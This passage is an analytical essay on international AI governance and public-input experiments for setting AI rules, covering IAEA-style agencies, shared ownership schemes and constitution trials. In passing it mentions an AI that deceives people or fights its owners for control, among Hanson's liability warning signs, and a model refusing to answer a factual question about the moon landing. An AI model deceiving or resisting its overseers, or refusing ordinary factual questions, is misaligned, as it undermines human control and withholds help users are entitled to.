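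The history still gives some support to people with ambitious ideas, since the plan to give up a monopoly on the world's most powerful weapon did become official American policy. But the plan's backing was weak and brief, and what survived was much smaller. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026), a blog post that looks for lessons about superintelligence, traces the step from Baruch's Authority to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which took up partial measures against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1957. One of its tentative lessons is that a single powerful monopoly may be far less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement.

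### OpenAI and the atomic agency

By 2023 most people who proposed international bodies for AI modelled them on existing agencies. In May OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" (International Atomic Energy Agency) for the most advanced projects. An international authority would oversee any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether systems met safety standards, limit how widely developers deployed them, and set security requirements. Companies could first adopt some of these requirements voluntarily, and individual countries could then make them law. Projects below the threshold would not need licences or audits. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, also supported the idea of an AI agency modelled on the IAEA.

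OpenAI wanted the agency to concentrate on existential risk and let individual countries decide other matters, such as what an AI may say. It also mentioned that the leading developers could coordinate by joining a joint project set up by governments or by agreeing, with the new agency's backing, to limit how fast AI capabilities grow each year. These are large proposals for a company to make about its own industry, but in 2023 the idea of an agency modelled on the atomic agency got most of the attention.

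The company said it preferred inspection to prohibition because stopping superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail. But an agency that must inspect every project above the threshold has to find them all first, which takes most of the surveillance needed to enforce a ban. The better argument for inspection is that countries have less reason to hide a project if they expect to be allowed to continue it.

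The real IAEA also has trouble doing its job. Quartz's *OpenAI sees the IAEA as the future model for regulating* points out that North Korea, a member since 1974, threw out the agency's inspectors and left in 1994. In 2019, the agency's director general said it was struggling to keep up with inspections because of budget cuts and the spread of nuclear technology.

### What inspectors would count

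IAEA inspectors mostly check quantities. A country declares how much nuclear material it has and where, and inspectors compare its records with their own measurements. The agency's basic unit is roughly the amount needed to make one bomb, which for plutonium is 8 kilograms. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, a 1% measurement error could make inspectors lose track of 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs, so they also use seals, cameras and dust samples.

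The nearest equivalents in AI are fairly easy to find, but each comparison fails somewhere.

| Nuclear inspection | Equivalent in AI | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium and enriched uranium | Advanced chips | The same chips do ordinary commercial work |
| Enrichment plants | Large data centres | Inspectors can see the building but not what the computers are doing |
| Production of bomb material | A large training run | The necessary computing gets cheaper every year |
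| A finished bomb | A trained model | Anyone who obtains the file can copy it |

In one respect, AI inspectors would have an easier job than nuclear inspectors, because they could count individual chips instead of estimating how much nuclear material is dissolved in a tank of acid. Only a few countries make advanced chips or host most of the cloud computing industry, and large data centres use a great deal of electricity. This is why OpenAI thought tracking computing power and energy might make its proposed agency workable.

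The falling cost of computing is a harder problem. A bomb needs about as much plutonium now as it did decades ago, but the cost of training an AI model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years, according to estimates cited in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train would cost $100,000 six years later. If the agency keeps its threshold fixed, dangerous models will fall below it, but if it keeps lowering the threshold, it will have to inspect thousands of ordinary firms. The agency could therefore delay the spread of a dangerous capability and give people time to prepare defences, but it could not contain the capability permanently by counting chips.

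AI might ease the conflict between inspection and secrecy that was so damaging in 1946. Ho and colleagues suggest that automated monitoring could check large training runs closely without revealing the developer's methods. Countries would still have to agree on the monitoring software and trust that nobody had tampered with it. Ho and colleagues note that negotiations over verification were fraught for chemical weapons and unsuccessful for biological ones.

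### Four institutions

Ho and colleagues wrote the best guide to the options of 2023, because it sets out the difficulties of each. They divide the work of international governance into functions, such as building agreement about risks, setting standards and distributing technology, and group these functions under four possible institutions.

| Institution | Function | Powers | Precedents | Weakest point |
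|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Assess risks and opportunities | Publishes reports that bind nobody | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Little research to assess, and political pressure on the experts |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards and help countries adopt them | Possibly audits, certificates and inspections | IAEA, International Civil Aviation Organization | Countries may not join, and standards may lag behind the technology |
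| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop or buy advanced AI and share it | Decides who gets access | Gavi (the vaccine alliance), the IAEA's fuel bank | May spread dangerous technology |
| AI Safety Project | Do safety research on a large scale | Uses pooled computers, and models that companies agree to share | CERN (the European physics laboratory) | Companies may refuse access, and researchers may leave the labs that need them |

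The commission would need many scientists and a large literature, as the climate panel does. For the panel's latest assessment, 234 scientists from 66 countries drew on 14,000 papers, and no comparable literature on the risks of advanced AI existed in 2023. The panel's members approve key documents line by line, which helps governments to accept them but takes time. Ho and colleagues wonder whether smaller, less official groups of scientists would cope better with such a fast-changing technology.

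The Collaborative is the closest of the four to the Atomic Development Authority, which Ho and colleagues list among its precedents. It would hold powerful AI on behalf of many countries and could offer access as a reward for accepting safety rules. It could also use its AI to fix weaknesses in computer security or watch for misuse. In 1946 the Authority's planners hoped to give countries nuclear fuel that was useless for weapons, but it turned out that they could not really make such fuel. The Collaborative would similarly need models that are useful for nearly everything except an attack. Ho and colleagues suggest excluding countries that would probably use the technology for war, although those are the countries the others most need in an agreement.

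The Governance Organization needs a way to make countries join. One model is civil aviation, where countries close their airspace to flights from places the aviation body has not certified. Robert Trager, who co-wrote the paper, developed this into a full scheme with other colleagues later in 2023. An international body would certify countries instead of companies, after checking that each country's regulators enforced the common standards. Members would refuse imports made with AI from an uncertified country and stop selling that country advanced chips. The body would need few inspectors of its own, and governments would keep control of their companies.

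Trade penalties work best against a country that depends on foreign markets and chips, so they would put less pressure on the United States or China than on almost any other country. The scheme also covers only civilian AI, which makes it easier to negotiate but leaves out the military projects that the planners of 1946 most wanted to control.

Five of the eleven people who wrote the paper on the four institutions, including Dafoe, worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, or had a contract with OpenAI. The companies that an agency would inspect therefore had a large part in describing it. This doesn't make the analysis wrong, and the eleven sharply criticise their own proposals.

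The same year, Matthijs Maas and José Villalobos reviewed the wider literature in *International AI Institutions* and found seven models. Besides scientific consensus, enforcement, joint research and the distribution of benefits, their list includes forums for political agreement, bodies that coordinate national policies, and bodies that stabilise a dangerous situation or respond to emergencies. Maas and Villalobos sort institutions by function, which is useful to a diplomat who has noticed a gap in what existing bodies cover, but two agencies with the same function can have very different constitutions. An enforcement agency in which every country has one vote would fall under the same heading as one in which two countries decide everything.

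### 2025: shared ownership

Two 2025 proposals dealt more directly with ownership and control. One, from Forethought, suggested Intelsat, the satellite organisation, as a model for building AGI jointly. MacAskill liked Intelsat's temporary terms, and the way it divided power is just as relevant. The United States began with about 61% of the shares and the same proportion of the votes. The permanent agreement of the 1970s limited each member to 40% of the votes. The United States therefore agreed to give up its majority despite its large technical lead, without a war or a world government.

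An AGI project would be a much harder test, because superintelligence might let one member dominate the others, unlike a satellite network. Intelsat's members also turned it from an intergovernmental organisation into a private company in 2001.

Bostrom, who in 2019 had set out the case for strong global governance, now proposed a scheme that needs no new world body. Under Open Global Investment, private companies build AGI, and people, funds and governments around the world can buy shares in them. Existing company law protects the shareholders. The host government taxes and regulates the companies as it does others, though it probably regulates them more closely. Foreign shareholders in the leading company lose less if it wins, so they have less reason to support a race against it.

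He also saw an advantage in having two centres of power. Under his scheme, a decision would need the approval of both the company and the host government, whereas a government that built AGI in a secret national project could do whatever it liked with it. Governments could buy shares but wouldn't have to, so the scheme wouldn't depend on huge public spending, and company leaders would probably dislike it less than nationalisation.

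In an online discussion of the proposal, one critic objected that it would give founders and early investors a legitimate claim to an enormous share of the future, although in his view they had made catastrophe more likely. He had turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic at a valuation of $1 billion, and by the time of the discussion the company was planning to raise money at $170 billion. Bostrom answered that these people had invested under the existing rules, and that there should be a presumption against confiscating their gains afterwards. He suggested that governments could still tax them, for example by taking an extra 10% of income above $1 trillion, so a founder who made $3 trillion would pay an additional $200 billion.

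Opening the shares to everyone also doesn't make ownership equal. If the price rises 170-fold, someone who invested $100 has $17,000, someone who invested $1 million has $170 million, and those who had no money to invest gain nothing. Small shareholders don't gain much control either, because a founder can sell shares carrying 49% of the votes and still outvote everyone else.

The other main objection is that shareholders may profit from a risk that everyone bears. Bostrom replied that governments could forbid activities that create such risks under his scheme. A commenter pointed out that if the rules are strict enough to stop profitable but dangerous work, company leaders may no longer find the scheme agreeable, and their agreement was supposed to be one of its strengths.

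Another participant brought up Hanson's proposal for how courts might help. AI companies would pay damages of (M + H) × F^N, where H is the harm and N is how many of eight warning signs contributed to it, such as an AI that improved itself, deceived people or fought its owners for control. Lawmakers would choose M and F. If M and H were both $1 billion, F were 2 and five signs were present, the company would owe $64 billion. Companies might have to carry insurance for such sums, which would give insurers a reason to watch them. This could deter companies from taking risks that end in near misses. It would not help after a disaster that left nobody to sue, or if the company no longer had to obey courts.

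### Where things stood in October 2026

Governments have mostly set up institutions for discussion. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue in which governments and others discuss AI governance. The panel resembles the commission that Ho and colleagues described. The Assembly asked it for reports that inform policy without prescribing it, which is also the climate panel's rule.

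In September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. In its own statement, China calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange is due by November. In a crisis, the channel could let one government explain that an AI's attack was an accident before the other retaliates, but it doesn't let either side inspect the other's data centres.

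Four days after that announcement, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, AP reported. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported. Amodei had asked for more in a September essay on pacing AI development. He wanted outside evaluators working within the companies, coordination across the industry and finally cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, but the other two depend on people neither company controls.

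None of these measures amounts to Dafoe's second model, in which an agency checks compliance and rules on violations. Even his first model is only partly in place, because the United States and China have not agreed on what a safe system is.

### Who could dismiss the inspectors?

People who copy an existing agency also copy the checks on its power, which suit a fairly weak agency. The IAEA works for its member states, whose representatives appoint its director. If they dislike what it does, they can cut its budget or, like North Korea, leave. This seriously weakens it as an inspectorate, but also keeps it from ruling anyone. An agency strong enough to control superintelligence would have to be impossible for any country to defund or leave. It would then need some other check on its power, and none of the agencies it is modelled on has one.

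The 2023 proposals say little about this. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear which procedures would make a governance organisation both legitimate and effective. They discuss broad and narrow membership, but not how to remove a leadership that misuses its powers. Under Open Global Investment, shareholders can vote out a board, but those with the most shares get the most votes. MacAskill's voting rules for a joint project are more specific than any of these, and they give the deciding votes to governments, including some that their own citizens cannot remove.

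It is also unclear whose interests an agency would serve once it had prevented a catastrophe. An agency that dealt only with existential risk, as OpenAI proposed, would not cover a safe superintelligence that made one company or country supreme. OpenAI did add that people around the world should democratically decide the limits within which AI systems operate, but said it didn't yet know how to design a mechanism for this and planned to experiment.

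## 2023 to 2026: asking the public which values AI should follow

The same month, OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 in *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) for trials of a democratic process to decide what rules AI systems should follow, "within the bounds defined by the law". In a democratic input experiment, members of the public help to write or choose the rules for an AI system's behaviour. Anthropic and Meta soon ran trials of their own. Dafoe had asked in 2018 which values different groups could unite around in a world with AGI. The companies asked much narrower questions, such as what a chatbot should tell someone who asks about vaccines.

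### Fair principles instead of true ones

The philosopher Iason Gabriel, of DeepMind, had already argued for narrowing the question in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He warned that an AI that follows instructions literally may give its users what they ask for but not what they want, as happened to King Midas when he asked that everything he touched turn to gold. An AI that follows the preferences people reveal by their behaviour will also serve their addictions and malice, and one that serves its user's interests may steal for that user. Gabriel concluded that an AI should follow moral principles that leave room for people's instructions but also limit them, which left him with the question of whose principles it should follow.

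Gabriel objected to one answer, which is to find the true moral theory and build it into machines. He doubted that any existing theory is wholly true, but his main objection would apply even to a true one. People hold different reasonable beliefs about how to live, and those who had found the truth probably couldn't convince everyone else by evidence and reason alone, so they would have to impose it. They would also have to impose the conclusions of a long reflection, unless those conclusions persuaded everybody.

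Gabriel therefore looked for principles that people could accept as fair despite their moral disagreements. This narrows the question, because people need to agree only on principles for one subject, and they can do so for different reasons. For example, a devout Christian and an atheist utilitarian might both want a chatbot to refuse to help a torturer. Gabriel also expected people to choose different principles for different kinds of AI, such as a personal assistant and a system with a public role in healthcare.

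He discussed three ways to find such principles. The first is to look for what people already agree on, and his main candidate is human rights. Most people accept a right not to suffer violence, but that right gives a designer little guidance about what an AI should do. Rights to food, healthcare and education give more guidance but have less support. A survey of 84 codes of AI ethics had found that they converged on five principles, including transparency and fairness, but companies had written the largest share of the codes, and their writers disagreed about what the principles meant.

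The second is Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or their place in society. Gabriel thought they would probably want safe AI and some human control over it, and might insist that it benefit the world's worst-off people. Since nobody can go behind the veil, a philosopher has to work out what the people there would choose.

The third is to combine people's actual views by discussion and voting. Social choice theorists have proved that every method of combining individual rankings breaks at least one of a few mild conditions, so Gabriel didn't expect a perfect procedure. But a vote can give principles legitimacy, because people have actually endorsed them. He left open who should vote, including whether the votes should go to individuals or states. He also wanted any process to be fair, concrete, stable and inclusive, and to allow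 for the possibility that most people are morally mistaken. This last requirement is especially hard for a poll to meet, since it records what people think now. Yudkowsky had wanted to extrapolate people's wishes partly for this reason.

### OpenAI's ten grants

Nearly 1,000 applicants from 113 countries sought grants from OpenAI. A committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts chose ten teams, with members from 12 countries. OpenAI summarised their work in *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024).

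The Democratic Fine-Tuning team built a chatbot that gave people scenarios and turned their answers into "value cards", which participants could review and evaluate. This approach records both what people care about in a situation and whether they like a rule.

Another team, Collective Dialogues, wanted policies that opposing political groups would all support. Its process included deliberation by participants, AI-generated policy clauses, editing by experts and a final vote. Every guideline the team produced with American participants, including one on vaccine information, had over 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents alike. This is encouraging, although the team was looking for wording that all three groups would like. People who agree on a sentence about vaccines may still disagree about what a chatbot should say to a particular worried parent.

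OpenAI reported several lessons:

- Public opinion often changed, sometimes from one day to the next.
- People recruited online tended to be more optimistic about AI, and most teams struggled to reach people with poor internet access.
- Speech recognition worked badly in several Filipino languages, which made it hard for one team to transcribe its discussions.
- A small group in each Collective Dialogues session thought it wrong to stop an AI assistant from answering certain questions, whatever the reason. Majority votes gave results that these people strongly disliked.
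- Some participants were nervous about the use of AI in writing policy. After deliberating, many became more hopeful that the public could help to guide AI.

The first lesson suggests that lasting principles will be hard to write. Some of the daily change may be noise from small samples and slightly different questions. But if opinions do change that fast, a company could get the answer it wants by choosing when to ask. Participants seem to have understood that rules would need changing. On average, 85% supported a clause saying that the chosen policy should be updated as new issues arise and AI's capabilities evolve.

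Inclusive.AI offered a possible remedy for the problem of the small group with strong views. Each participant could spread voting tokens over many statements, putting more on the issues that mattered most to them. This method is similar to the quadratic voting that had interested Karnofsky. Inclusive.AI found that people consider a voting method fairer and more democratic if it shows how strongly voters feel and gives everyone an equal say.

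OpenAI then set up a "Collective Alignment" team to build a system for collecting public input and using it to shape its models.

### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

Anthropic went further and trained a model on the public's answers. Its method, Constitutional AI, uses a list of principles called a constitution. For each prompt, a grader model picks which of two responses better fits a principle, and the developers use these judgements to train the chatbot. Anthropic's employees had written the constitution for its chatbot, Claude. In 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that develops ways for the public to influence technology, tried to get one from the American public. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment in detail.

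A survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and region. The organisers accepted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because others had submitted confused or irrelevant statements in the pilots. But 42% of Americans hadn't heard of ChatGPT that March, so the sample represents people already following the subject.

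Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The organisers supplied the first 21 statements. Each participant had to vote on 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before adding one. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

The Collective Intelligence Project removed statements that were hateful, meaningless, duplicated, irrelevant or technically infeasible, which left 275. Anthropic admits in its own account, also called *Collective Constitutional AI*, that some of these decisions were subjective. One rejected statement was that people with a criminal record should not be allowed to use AI. That is a bad idea, but it was one of the few statements about who should have access to the technology.

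Next, software placed the participants on a two-dimensional map, with people who voted alike close together, and found two clusters. These had 708 and 386 people before the organisers removed invalid entries. Each statement's score was the estimated share of one cluster that agreed with it multiplied by the estimated share of the other. If 90% of one cluster and 80% of the other agreed, the score was 0.72.

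The organisers took statements from the top of the ranking until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. The lowest-ranked statement they included had a score of 0.723. They merged similar statements and reworded the results as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful."

### When a majority is not enough

An example with invented numbers shows how this differs from a majority vote. Suppose 700 people in group A and 300 in group B all vote on three rules for a chatbot.

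| Rule | Support in A | Support in B | Support overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never discuss politics | 95% | 20% | 72.5% | 0.19 |
| Always name a source | 100% | 60% | 88% | 0.60 |
| Admit mistakes | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 |

All three rules would easily win a majority vote, and the rule about sources would get the most votes. With a cut-off of 0.723, only the rule about mistakes gets into the constitution, because too much of the support for the other two comes from group A. A rule equally popular in both groups needs about 85% support in each to get in.

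*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the collective constitution still involves a kind of majority rule. The scoring method partly answers this objection, because the smaller group can block what the larger one wants. But it protects only groups that the software finds. People with disabilities, for example, won't form a cluster unless they vote differently from everyone else across many statements. The score also depends on the number of clusters. If the software had found three clusters and 86% of each supported the rule about mistakes, the rule would have scored 0.64.

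The scores are also imprecise. Even if every vote had gone to the 275 surviving statements, each would have had about 139 votes on average, and only about 50 of those would have come from the smaller group. If 85% of 50 people agree, the standard error is about five percentage points, so many statements near the cut-off probably passed or failed by chance.

A larger problem is that the method leaves out the hardest disagreements. The organisers dropped one statement that put the common good before individual rights and another that put individual liberty before collective welfare, because the groups did not agree on them. Dafoe had asked how institutions should mediate between conflicting values, and this constitution mostly leaves that question open. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left trade-offs between the principles to the model.

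The public constitution shares about half of its ideas with Anthropic's. It puts more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and tends to encourage good behaviour instead of forbidding bad behaviour. Some of its principles give little guidance. For example, a grader told to "Choose the response that has the most good qualities" still has to decide which qualities are good.

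### Did the public's rules change the model?

Anthropic trained two small models in the same way, one on each constitution. Some early versions answered the greeting "hey" by apologising for previous harmful responses, so the team reduced the weight of the harmlessness data in training.

The finished models were about equally capable. The public model scored 72.3% on a test of language understanding and 85.6% on school mathematics, while the standard model scored 72.4% and 85.2%. Human raters found the two about equally helpful. The standard model did slightly better on harmlessness, by a barely statistically significant 22 points on the Elo scale used to rank chess players. On the usual version of that scale, a 22-point lead means winning about 53% of comparisons.

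The public model differed most clearly from the standard model on a test for social stereotypes, where it showed less bias in all nine categories, especially disability. It also seemed more willing to answer contentious questions that have a factual answer. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the standard model refused to answer.

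The two models differed only in their constitutions, so the experiment is good evidence that the text made a difference. It is weaker evidence that public participation helped, because Anthropic's staff could have written a principle about disability themselves and might have got the same improvement. Huang and colleagues also did not measure how closely each model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) pointed out that nobody had yet investigated this for individual principles.

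The experiment also bears on a doubt Gabriel raised in 2020 about whether engineers could first solve the technical problem of alignment and then load whatever values people chose. Anthropic took what looks like this approach when it changed the constitution and kept everything else the same, including the database of prompts. Its team later thought that reusing the prompts was probably a mistake, because some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to them. A principle about disability has little effect on training if few of the prompts involve disability. The team also doubted that it could have trained the models without close help from the method's inventors, so outsiders would find it hard to carry out the public's instructions themselves.

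### Meta's forums and DeepMind's mediator

Participants in Anthropic's trial voted on one another's statements but never talked to one another. Meta used Deliberative Polling, in which people answer a survey, discuss the subject in small groups and then answer the survey again. This lets the organisers see how discussion changes people's views.

In October 2023, 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States took part in a forum on chatbots, according to *Navigating the Future of AI*, by Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Social Media Today reported that most participants in each country thought AI had had a positive impact. A year later Meta held another forum with 887 people from India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa, according to its list of *Community Forums*. This sample was very different from the usual Western ones, which partly answers the complaint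 that companies consult only people like their own employees.

Meta still chose the questions. According to *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025), one question in 2024 was how AI agents should "provide proactive, personalized experiences for users". Participants who don't want proactive or personalized agents have to start by disputing the question. A defender could argue that a forum with no set subject would produce very little that a company could use. Anthropic's pilots support this, because participants were often confused until they saw examples. But Polis offers a compromise in which the sponsor chooses the subject and participants write most of the statements.

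DeepMind's "Habermas Machine", named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, helps people agree on an answer to a given question. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024) tested it with small British groups discussing subjects such as Brexit, immigration and the minimum wage. Each person writes an opinion, and the machine drafts a statement that the whole group might endorse. The participants criticise the draft, and the machine revises it. Its designers trained it to write the statements the group would approve of most.

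Tessler and colleagues report that the 5,734 participants in their experiments preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Participants often moved towards a shared view. The revised statements gave dissenting opinions a prominent place, although one might expect a system that seeks approval to ignore dissenters or write something bland.

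None of this was about rules for AI, but the machine could help people write them. It resembles Yudkowsky's proposal but is more modest, since it starts from opinions that people have actually written, and they can reject the result. The main new danger is that whoever trains the mediator could slightly bias its drafts, and participants who see only the finished statement might not notice. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, makes a different criticism, that AI should support the human relationships on which democratic participation depends. People who reach agreement by correcting a machine's drafts may learn less about one another than people who argue face to face.

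### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* compared the Model Spec with the opinions of about 1,000 people in 19 countries.

Without reading the Model Spec, each participant ranked four possible responses to each of between five and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained the rankings. An AI model then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed most about political and sexual content and about criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

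The 80% figure is hard to interpret. If it measures how often a person and the AI ranked a pair of responses in the same order, they would agree 50% of the time by chance. OpenAI acknowledges that the AI's earlier training on human preferences may also have brought its rankings closer to the participants' rankings.

About a third of the participants lived in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's people. The other 18 countries averaged about 37 participants each. Even a random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, so the study can't show much about any one of those countries. Everyone also had to read English, and recruiting more participants wouldn't correct that bias.

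OpenAI used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposed changes. In the first, an AI looked for patterns, suggested new wording and tested whether the new wording brought the rankings closer to the public's. In the second, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and an AI checked them against the participants' explanations. The researcher noticed some things the automated method missed. For example, people wanted the model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent.

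OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. LLMBase (2025), an AI news site, reports that the changes included new guidance on political content. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. It also said it was less likely to adopt changes to the highest-ranking rules in the Model Spec, so the public had the least influence over the rules that override all the others.

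Critics can fairly say that such results don't bind anyone. Meta likewise says its forums "inform product and policy decisions". A Meta representative told Democracy Technologies that "the commitment is very real", but the company was still working out how to use the public's input at the time.

OpenAI can reasonably answer that its participants judged one conversation at a time, and that someone who likes a persuasive political message in a single chat may not have considered what happens if a campaign sends millions of them. A thousand people whose opinions may change next week are also a weak basis for a binding decision. But these are reasons to give participants more information and time, and perhaps a second vote after the company has explained its objections, rather than to give the company the last word. OpenAI did at least publish the data and discuss proposals it had turned down,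 so outsiders can argue with its decisions.

### Who writes the constitutions

Anthropic's current constitution for Claude dates from January 2026. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists five people as authors, along with "several Claude models" and many other contributors. Amanda Askell, a philosopher at the company, wrote most of the text, and Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts of many sections, according to Anthropic's announcement as reposted by Currier (2026). Chris Olah, Jared Kaplan and Holden Karnofsky also made significant contributions. Karnofsky had asked his readers in 2022 where to find experts on ideal governance.

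The text is very different from the public's list of principles. It has over 35,000 tokens, the pieces of words that a language model processes (Willison 2026, *Claude's new constitution*). Much of it explains reasons because, Vice reported, Anthropic had come to think that a model needs to understand why its developers want it to behave in certain ways. Such a document is harder for the public to write. A thousand people can vote on 275 separate sentences, but they can't easily vote on a long argument whose parts depend on each other. They could still vote on its main conclusions or choose between complete drafts.

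The role of Claude models raises the problem of engineered consent that Bostrom and Shulman discussed, because Anthropic trained these models to have certain values. The models may still help find passages that a model would misunderstand.

Anthropic expects to revise the constitution and says that parts of it may later look deeply wrong. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, a commentary on the document, asks for a rule about how the company makes changes. Under this rule, Anthropic would always consult the philosopher Amanda Askell and the latest version of Opus, Claude's most capable line, and would say publicly if it overruled either of them. This would make it harder to change the text quietly. It would also give Askell and Claude a formal right to be consulted, which no member of the public has.

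OpenAI's staff also make the final decisions about the Model Spec. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company says it is investing in methods such as collective alignment to "help keep humanity in control of how AI is used". "Control" is a strong word for this process, because the company picks the prompts, interprets the answers and decides which changes to accept.

### Rules for the model and power over its owner

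Even if these companies had adopted every rule the public wanted, they would have given up little power. They could still have decided when to train a more capable model, which governments could buy it and what to do with the profits. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that OpenAI limited its 2023 grants to model behaviour, although it recognised that usage guidelines and AI's economic effects might also benefit from democratic oversight. Huang and colleagues warned that their work could do harm if it distracted people from the need for public input into how AI companies are run.

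The best reply is that a model's behaviour may limit what people in power can do. A dictator who relies on AI needs it to obey him. One principle in the public constitution favours the response "least likely to control, rule, or lead humans", although Anthropic used that constitution only to train a small experimental model. If AI systems take over the work of soldiers and officials, rules about what they refuse to do could partly replace the safeguard that Dafoe feared autonomous weapons would remove. But this would depend on who controls the training, since a company could also train a model to obey.

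The trials also help ideal governance by providing some of the cases and feedback that Karnofsky wanted. Researchers now have records of how real people use voting methods that hardly any government has tried. Larger institutions could also adopt the requirement of support from more than one group. MacAskill's draft for an international AGI project already has a similar rule for major decisions.

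The organisers of the 2023 trial had to remove nonsense and duplicates, but nobody had much reason to cheat in a vote on whether a chatbot should be polite. If the same vote decided what a superintelligence would do, governments and companies would have strong reasons to recruit voters, invent participants or split their supporters into separate groups to gain extra vetoes.
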